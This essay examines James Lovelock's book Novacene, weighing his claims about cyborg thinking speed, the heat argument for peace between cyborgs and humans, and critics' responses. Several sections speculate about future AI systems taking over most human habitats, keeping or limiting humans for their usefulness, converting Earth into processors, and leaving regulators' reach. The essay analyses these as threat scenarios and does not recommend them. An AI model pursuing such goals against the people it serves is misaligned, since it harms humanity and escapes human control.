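### How slow plants are

Plants have no nerves, but electrical signals travel through them. In the Venus flytrap, the signals move at roughly ten centimetres per second. Signals that spread from a wound in other plants can be as slow as a millimetre per second. Signals in the fastest human nerves are 1,000 times faster than the flytrap's and 100,000 times faster than the wound signals, so Lovelock's figure of 10,000 is a fair middle value.

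Comparing movement gives very different results. A person walks about 12 million times faster than a shoot that grows a centimetre a day. But a Venus flytrap can close in about a tenth of a second after an insect touches its trigger hairs twice, which is faster than most people can press a button when a light comes on. The trap closes quickly because the plant slowly built up tension in its leaves beforehand. The plant then takes days to digest the insect and reopen the trap.

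The larger difficulty is that plants, unlike people, have no brain, and it is doubtful whether they think at all. Lovelock told Discover that human thinking is 10,000 times faster than that of plants, but plants are only known to sense and respond to their surroundings. A time-lapse film removes the difference in speed. It shows a bean shoot swinging in circles until it finds a pole and climbs it, which looks surprisingly purposeful, but it reveals no language. A cyborg that recorded people for a day and played the recording back at 10,000 times the speed would find language, plans and arguments.

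Lovelock thought negotiations between humans and cyborgs were almost impossible to imagine, partly because cyborgs would think so much faster. At his own ratio, though, a reply that took a person ten seconds to speak would take about 28 hours from the cyborg's point of view. People have negotiated treaties by letters that took much longer to arrive, and the cyborg could do other things while it waited.

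### Faster and more intelligent

In the extract, Lovelock went from saying that cyborgs would think 10,000 times faster than us to saying that they would be "thousands then millions of times more intelligent than us". He did not explain what being a million times more intelligent would mean. Others also moved from speed to intelligence when they summarised the book. According to The Economist's *Cyborgs will save humanity, says James Lovelock*, cyborgs think thousands of times faster than people and are therefore as much cleverer than people as people are than plants. Appleyard wrote that humans would seem as "slow-witted" as plants, which could mean either that they think slowly or that they are unintelligent. The publisher, Penguin Random House, kept closer to the argument and mentioned only the speed and how cyborgs would regard people.

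In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom had distinguished a "speed superintelligence", which can do everything a human mind can do but much faster, from a "quality superintelligence", which is also far better at thinking. Speed helps with difficult problems because a faster mind can try more approaches and check more of its work before a deadline, but it does not give the mind ideas it could never have had. AlphaZero, for example, beat the chess program Stockfish by choosing better positions to examine, not by examining more of them.

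Lovelock's other comparison, with dogs, fits intelligence much better than speed. He told Discover that a human trying to understand a world run by cyborgs would be like a dog trying to understand a genius. A dog's nerves are about as fast as its owner's, so speed is not why it cannot follow a conversation. Vernor Vinge, whose work Lovelock had credited in 2014, made this point in 1993 when he asked whether a dog's mind, sped up enough to live through a thousand years, would ever reach a human insight. Slowing cyborgs down would help people understand them if they were only faster than humans, but not if they surpassed humans in intelligence as a genius surpasses a dog.

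### What Kew Gardens can and cannot show

When someone asked Lovelock how he could be interested in a form of life 10,000 times slower than himself, he replied by asking why people go to Kew Gardens, the botanic garden in London. He told BBC Science Focus that people like plants and have all kinds of relationships with them, and he saw no reason why cyborgs should not have a similar range of relationships with existing life. In the Nautilus adaptation, he suggested that cyborg scientists might exhibit "collections of live humans".

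This is a good answer to the question he was asked, because a slow form of life can interest a faster one, as plants interest botanists. But people also weed, log and harvest plants. Scientists at Kew estimated in 2020 that about two in five plant species were at risk of extinction, and clearing land for farming is one of the main causes. Most people who clear a forest do it because they want the land for something else, not because they dislike trees.

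A botanic garden also needs only a few specimens of each species, and its staff decide where they grow and whether they reproduce. Cyborgs could treat humans the same way, with interest and great care, after taking over almost everywhere humans now live. The comparison with pets is a little more comforting, because owners often become attached to their dogs. But people bred dogs over thousands of years to be good company, and cyborgs would have no such history with humans.

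The speed ratio is therefore a poor guide to how cyborgs would treat people. Humans treat orchids and weeds differently, although both are equally slow, because they want one and not the other. Lovelock came close to accepting this when he told Appleyard that humans would be "maintained, tolerated because of the useful things we do", by which he meant helping to keep the planet cool.

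## Whether cyborgs would keep humans, and why Lovelock welcomed them

Lovelock expected cyborgs to keep humans because both would need a cool planet. "Gaia will keep the peace," he wrote in the Nautilus adaptation of *Novacene*. He did not rely on programmers giving cyborgs rules about how to treat people. In the extract from the book reposted by Peter Fisk, he called a war between humans and machines "highly unlikely" because it would go against the cyborgs' interests.

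### The argument from heat

His argument has five steps:

1. The Sun is getting brighter, and in several hundred million years its heat will be more than life on Earth can take.
2. Electronic life might in theory survive at 200°C, but on a planet with oceans, conditions above about 50°C would destroy it along with organic life.
3. Cyborgs will therefore have to keep Earth well below 50°C.
4. Organic life is the available means of doing this, because plants on land and in the sea remove carbon dioxide from the air.
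5. Cyborgs will realise this and preserve organic life, with humans as their partners.

In 2014 Lovelock argued almost the opposite, that electronic life could take over once Earth became too hot for organic life. Such beings would have had no reason to stop the planet warming. By 2019 he believed that "by remarkable chance" both kinds of life had nearly the same upper temperature limit, and his case for peace between cyborgs and humans depends on that coincidence. He had also changed his mind about global warming. In *James Lovelock Looks Beyond Gaia* (2020), Appleyard recalls that the 2014 book played down the problem, and describes this as Lovelock "thinking in public".

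The Sun is brightening, though Lovelock explained it oddly, as if helium were a greenhouse gas that warmed the Sun. Fusion turns four hydrogen nuclei into one helium nucleus, which leaves fewer particles to hold up the Sun's core. The core contracts and gets hotter, which speeds up fusion.

The 50°C limit is much less well supported. Lovelock wrote only that a hotter Earth would be "corrosively destructive". Hot, damp, salty air does corrode metal, and saturated air holds six or seven times as much water vapour at 50°C as at 15°C, roughly Earth's average temperature today. But manufacturers rate many industrial chips for 85°C and some car chips for 125°C, and they seal them against damp. Beings that could design their own successors could presumably protect themselves in the same way.

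Cyborgs could also look for somewhere cooler. Herbert Girardet reports in *Gaia, cyborgs and the memory industry* (The Ecologist, 2025) that cooling can take about 40 per cent of a data centre's energy, and that developers are considering sites in cold regions, on the ocean floor and in space. Electronic systems do benefit from cold surroundings, as Lovelock supposed, but their owners have to cool only the building that houses them, rather than the whole planet.

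### Whether cyborgs would need plants or people

Plants do help to cool Earth. Carbon dioxide dissolves in rain to form a weak acid, which slowly breaks down rock. Rivers carry the carbon to the sea, where it ends up in limestone. Roots and soil microbes speed up the process, but it would continue more slowly on a lifeless planet with oceans.

The process also has a limit, because plants cannot live without carbon dioxide. By Lovelock and Whitfield's estimate and Kasting's later one, Earth would run out of carbon dioxide to remove in 100 million to 500 million years. Plants could then no longer cool the planet at about the time the Sun became dangerous, so cyborgs planning that far ahead would need another method.

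Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that cyborgs might put up mirrors to reduce the sunlight reaching Earth, and that people could conceivably do it too. The Sun brightens by roughly 1 per cent every 100 million years. To cancel that much brightening, a shade in space would need an area of at least 1.3 million square kilometres, more than twice the size of France, but its builders would have 100 million years to finish it.

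Tom Chivers, reviewing *Novacene* for UnHerd, mentions a stranger scheme from the book, in which transmitters at the poles cool the planet by broadcasting junk mail and banal entertainment into space. Chivers doubted that AIs this powerful would need to keep Earth recognisable. He thought they might remove the atmosphere, or turn the whole planet into memory banks and processors.

A defender of Lovelock could reply that forests already exist and maintain themselves, whereas someone has to build and repair a mirror. That is a good reason for cyborgs to rely on plants at first, but not once they have a better method in place.

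Crist objected in the London Review of Books that even if cyborgs needed plants and microbes, they might not need people, and wondered whether they would keep humans out of nostalgia or a sense of humour. Lovelock's best answer, in the BBC Science Focus interview, was that humans contribute to the planet "more on the intelligence level than the metabolic level". But he also expected cyborgs to become millions of times more intelligent than humans, so they would have little need for human intelligence.

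People might still be worth keeping if they did some useful job cheaply enough. A more capable being has limited time, so it can gain by leaving simpler work to others. Horses were worth keeping for the same reason, until engines could do their work for less than the cost of feeding them.

Humans are also the main cause of the present warming. Lovelock told Discover that part of the problem is that "there's just too many of us". A cyborg that agreed with him would have a reason to limit the number of people and what they burn.

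### Whether the threat is soon enough to matter

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air warms Earth about as much as a Sun nearly 2 per cent brighter would. The Sun takes almost 200 million years to brighten that much naturally, so its brightening gives cyborgs no urgent reason to cooperate with anyone or keep the peace. When Discover asked Lovelock whether cyborgs could survive the Sun's eventual overheating, he replied that they "may not worry" about a future that would seem so distant to them.

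The Economist reports a better version of the argument, in which a cooler planet would be more resilient to other shocks, such as a severe volcanic eruption. Most large eruptions cool Earth for a year or two, but the enormous ones at the end of the Permian period, about 252 million years ago, released enough carbon dioxide to heat it severely. A disaster like that could begin at any time, so cyborgs would have a reason to keep Earth cool now, though still no particular reason to do it with human help.

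Lovelock made one exception to his optimism, for adaptive computer systems on military platforms. In a passage that Girardet quotes, he described them as potentially "the deadliest idea yet introduced" for replacing humans and other organic life. He was right to worry, but a machine built for war would need a cool planet as much as any other cyborg. If self-interest might not stop it from destroying organic life, it is hard to see why it would reliably stop other cyborgs.

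### Mars, deep space and the end of organic Gaia

Lovelock expected cyborgs and humans to cooperate, "initially at least". He hoped that humans and the rest of organic life could have a "peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the change. People would no longer be the most intelligent creatures on Earth, but they would go on living in human societies, and the cyborgs would keep them entertained.

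After that, cyborgs might wonder why they should stay on Earth. Lovelock said in the extract that oxygen would be a nuisance to them and that Earth has far too much water for them, so they might move to Mars. Yet he told BBC Science Focus that nowhere in the solar system would be better for them than Earth, and that Mars "certainly wouldn't be". The extract fits his account of cyborgs better. Mars is dry, has almost no oxygen and gets less than half as much sunlight as Earth, so it might suit a being that feared heat and corrosion well.

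The cyborgs might instead stay and rebuild Earth to suit themselves. Powell, in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, describes an ecosystem like the one Lovelock had imagined in 2014, with trees that bear batteries instead of fruit. Powell writes that without green plants, oxygen levels would plummet and the sky would turn brown, but the oxygen would take a few million years to run down, and people would starve long before then. Lovelock thought that organic Gaia would "probably die" in the end and that cyborgs would not grieve for humans, just as people do not mourn their ancestor species.

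This ending undermines the argument for peace. If electronic life can eventually regulate the planet without organic life, cyborgs need plants and people only until they have built replacements. Lovelock gave very different estimates of how long the age might last. Powell reports about a billion years, while Appleyard reports about a century, because cyborgs would change the world so quickly. On the shorter estimate, the partnership could end within a human lifetime.

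The astronomer Martin Rees expected electronic minds to develop their greatest powers in deep space, "not on Earth nor even on Mars". In a lecture in April 2019, shortly before *Novacene* came out, Rees (*Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond*) imagined a few adventurers settling on Mars by 2100. They would be badly adapted to the planet and out of reach of regulators on Earth, so they would have the motive and the freedom to redesign themselves, and could become a new species within a few centuries. If their descendants became fully electronic, they would not need an atmosphere and might prefer zero gravity.

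In an essay for Nautilus, *Why Alien Life Will Be Robotic*, Rees adds that robots could build large structures in space from materials mined on asteroids or the Moon. Cyborgs that lived this way would have little use for Earth and might leave people alone. This is a more plausible route to peace than a shared fear of overheating. But Lovelock's cyborgs would begin on Earth, among the factories and power stations that made them, and would have no immediate reason to leave.

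### Parents of the "understanders"

Lovelock welcomed the cyborgs even though he thought they would probably outlast organic life. He valued humans above all as "understanders", the beings through whom the cosmos had come to know itself, and he expected cyborgs to understand the cosmos far better. He also thought they would bring about the third great change in how life used sunlight, by turning it directly into information. The first came about 3.4 billion years ago, when photosynthetic bacteria began turning sunlight into chemical energy, and the second came in 1712, when Newcomen's engine used the solar energy stored in coal to do mechanical work.

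Cyborgs could not have arisen without people. Lovelock told BBC Science Focus that Earth has no natural source of their components, such as ultrafine wires of pure, unbroken metal. Humans would therefore be the cyborgs' parents, which he thought partly made up for the damage humans had done to the planet. In Nautilus he wrote that the end of nearly four billion years of biological life should make people "proud as well as sad".

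Succession mattered so much to Lovelock because he believed there was no other intelligence anywhere, so if humans died out without successors, nothing would be left to understand the universe. One of his reasons was that evolution had taken 3.7 billion years to produce an organism that could understand the universe. He called this almost a third of the age of the cosmos, though it is closer to a quarter, and concluded that there had not been time for it to happen twice. But many stars are older than the Sun, and life around one of them could have had a head start of a billion years or more, as Rees and the astrophysicist Mario Livio point out in Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*.

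Lovelock's other reason for thinking humans are the only intelligent life came from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in 1950 why nobody has seen aliens if they exist. Lovelock argued that an earlier civilisation would have built its own AI, which would by now have spread so widely that astronomers could hardly miss it. Rees and Livio reply that electronic beings would no longer be subject to natural selection and might lead "quiet, contemplative lives". This reply is rather weak, because selection can continue among beings that design their own successors. If even a few of them chose to spread, their descendants would soon outnumber the descendants of those that stayed put. The lack of visible aliens is therefore some evidence for Lovelock's view, but intelligent life could also be very rare without being unique to Earth.

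### The purpose of the universe

Lovelock suspected that the universe had a purpose and that cyborgs might complete it. He relied on *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), in which John Barrow and Frank Tipler discuss several versions of the idea that we can learn something about the universe from the fact that observers exist. The physicist Orfeu Bertolami explains in *The new Geological Age that never was* (2026) that the weak version requires any description of the universe to allow for conditions in which self-aware observers can exist. This must be true, since people are here to describe the universe, but it does not follow that the universe exists to produce them. Lovelock needed this second, much stronger claim, and in Nautilus he was careful to write "if" Barrow and Tipler are right.

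In the extract, Lovelock wrote that he thought the "prime objective of the cosmos" was to convert all matter and radiation into information. According to Crist, *Novacene* treats the bit as the fundamental particle from which the universe is formed.

Bruce Clarke, a professor of literature and science at Texas Tech University, objected to this in *Lynn Margulis, Autopoietic Gaia, and the Novacene* (2020). In a passage that Crist quotes, Clarke argues that Lovelock mistook an abstraction for a substance and gave it the same standing as matter and energy. Margulis had described Gaia as autopoietic, meaning that it continually produces its own parts, as a living cell does. In his summary on Gaian Systems, Clarke concludes that Lovelock ultimately abandoned the living parts of Gaia in favour of bits. In *Information Is Not a Third Fundamental Quantity of the Universe* (2025), Cárdenas-García,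 Miller and Baluška also describe the idea that information is a basic quantity alongside matter and energy as widely accepted but flawed.

Clarke's objection is sound. When a computer saves a file, it rearranges the magnetism or electric charge in its memory without turning matter into anything else. The most that cyborgs could do is build more and more matter into devices that store and process information. In that case Lovelock's cosmic purpose conflicts with his case for peace, because forests and people are made of matter too. A cyborg that shared this purpose would have a motive to turn Earth into processors, as Chivers feared.

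Cyborgs would also be poor successors if they were not conscious. Chivers raised the possibility that machines could solve scientific problems and colonise the galaxy without anyone experiencing it, and thought that none of it would then matter. Rees and Livio similarly would welcome a future run by conscious machines, but would find it bleak if the machines had no inner life. Lovelock hoped that the whole cosmos might become conscious, but he seems to have assumed that anything intelligent enough to understand the universe would also be aware of it.

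Crist mainly objected to Lovelock's fatalism. She wrote that he never considers that people might stop burning fossil fuels in time to save their civilisations. She also argued that by describing the Anthropocene as a product of evolution, he made the damage seem natural and left "no room for justice" towards those who suffer from what a fairly small part of humanity has done. Lovelock was less fatalistic in conversation. He told BBC Science Focus that people could treat Earth better with far less effort than it would take to make Mars habitable. But Crist is right that calling something natural does not excuse it. Chivers made much the same point about AI, arguing that the result depends on what people build and that they give up responsibility for it if they assume it is inevitable.

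### How readers received the book

Penguin Random House promotes the paperback with favourable quotes from reviewers. Tim Radford wrote in Nature that the book "reads like undiluted Lovelock", Stephen Cave of the Financial Times called it "the collected wisdom of an elder of our tribe", and Steven Poole of the Guardian praised its clear explanations of hard science. In these quotes, the reviewers admire Lovelock and his writing, but none of them says that cyborgs will keep the peace.

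In *When Computers Rule the World*, John Gribbin acknowledged his connection to Lovelock as a friend and biographer. He judged Lovelock's book as important as anything else Lovelock had written and thought that sound scientific reasoning supported its claims. A review in Resurgence called the book "unapologetically loopy" but said there was some comfort in a future where humans are one link in the chain of life, which seemed better than outright extinction. Chivers liked many of the ideas but considered the book "essentially useless as a guide to the future".

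The astrobiologist David Grinspoon told Powell that the concept of Gaia is "quite key" to understanding life in the universe, but he argued that nobody can know how AI will turn out, because nobody knows how brains work or what consciousness is. This is a fair criticism of Lovelock's confidence about what cyborgs would want. It applies less to his claims about what they could do, since engineers have built very capable AI without answering either question.

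The word "Novacene" is still in occasional use. Bertolami adopted it in 2026 for the age of AI, though he prefers his own term, "Transientocene", because he thinks the present is changing too fast for a single layer of rock to represent it. He wants governments to regulate AI strongly, tax the replacement of human workers and limit how much energy AI-driven machines can use. He describes Lovelock as moderately optimistic about the Novacene, provided there is suitable regulation. Lovelock is less cautious in the extract, where he expected cyborgs to be free of human rules and trusted their self-interest instead.
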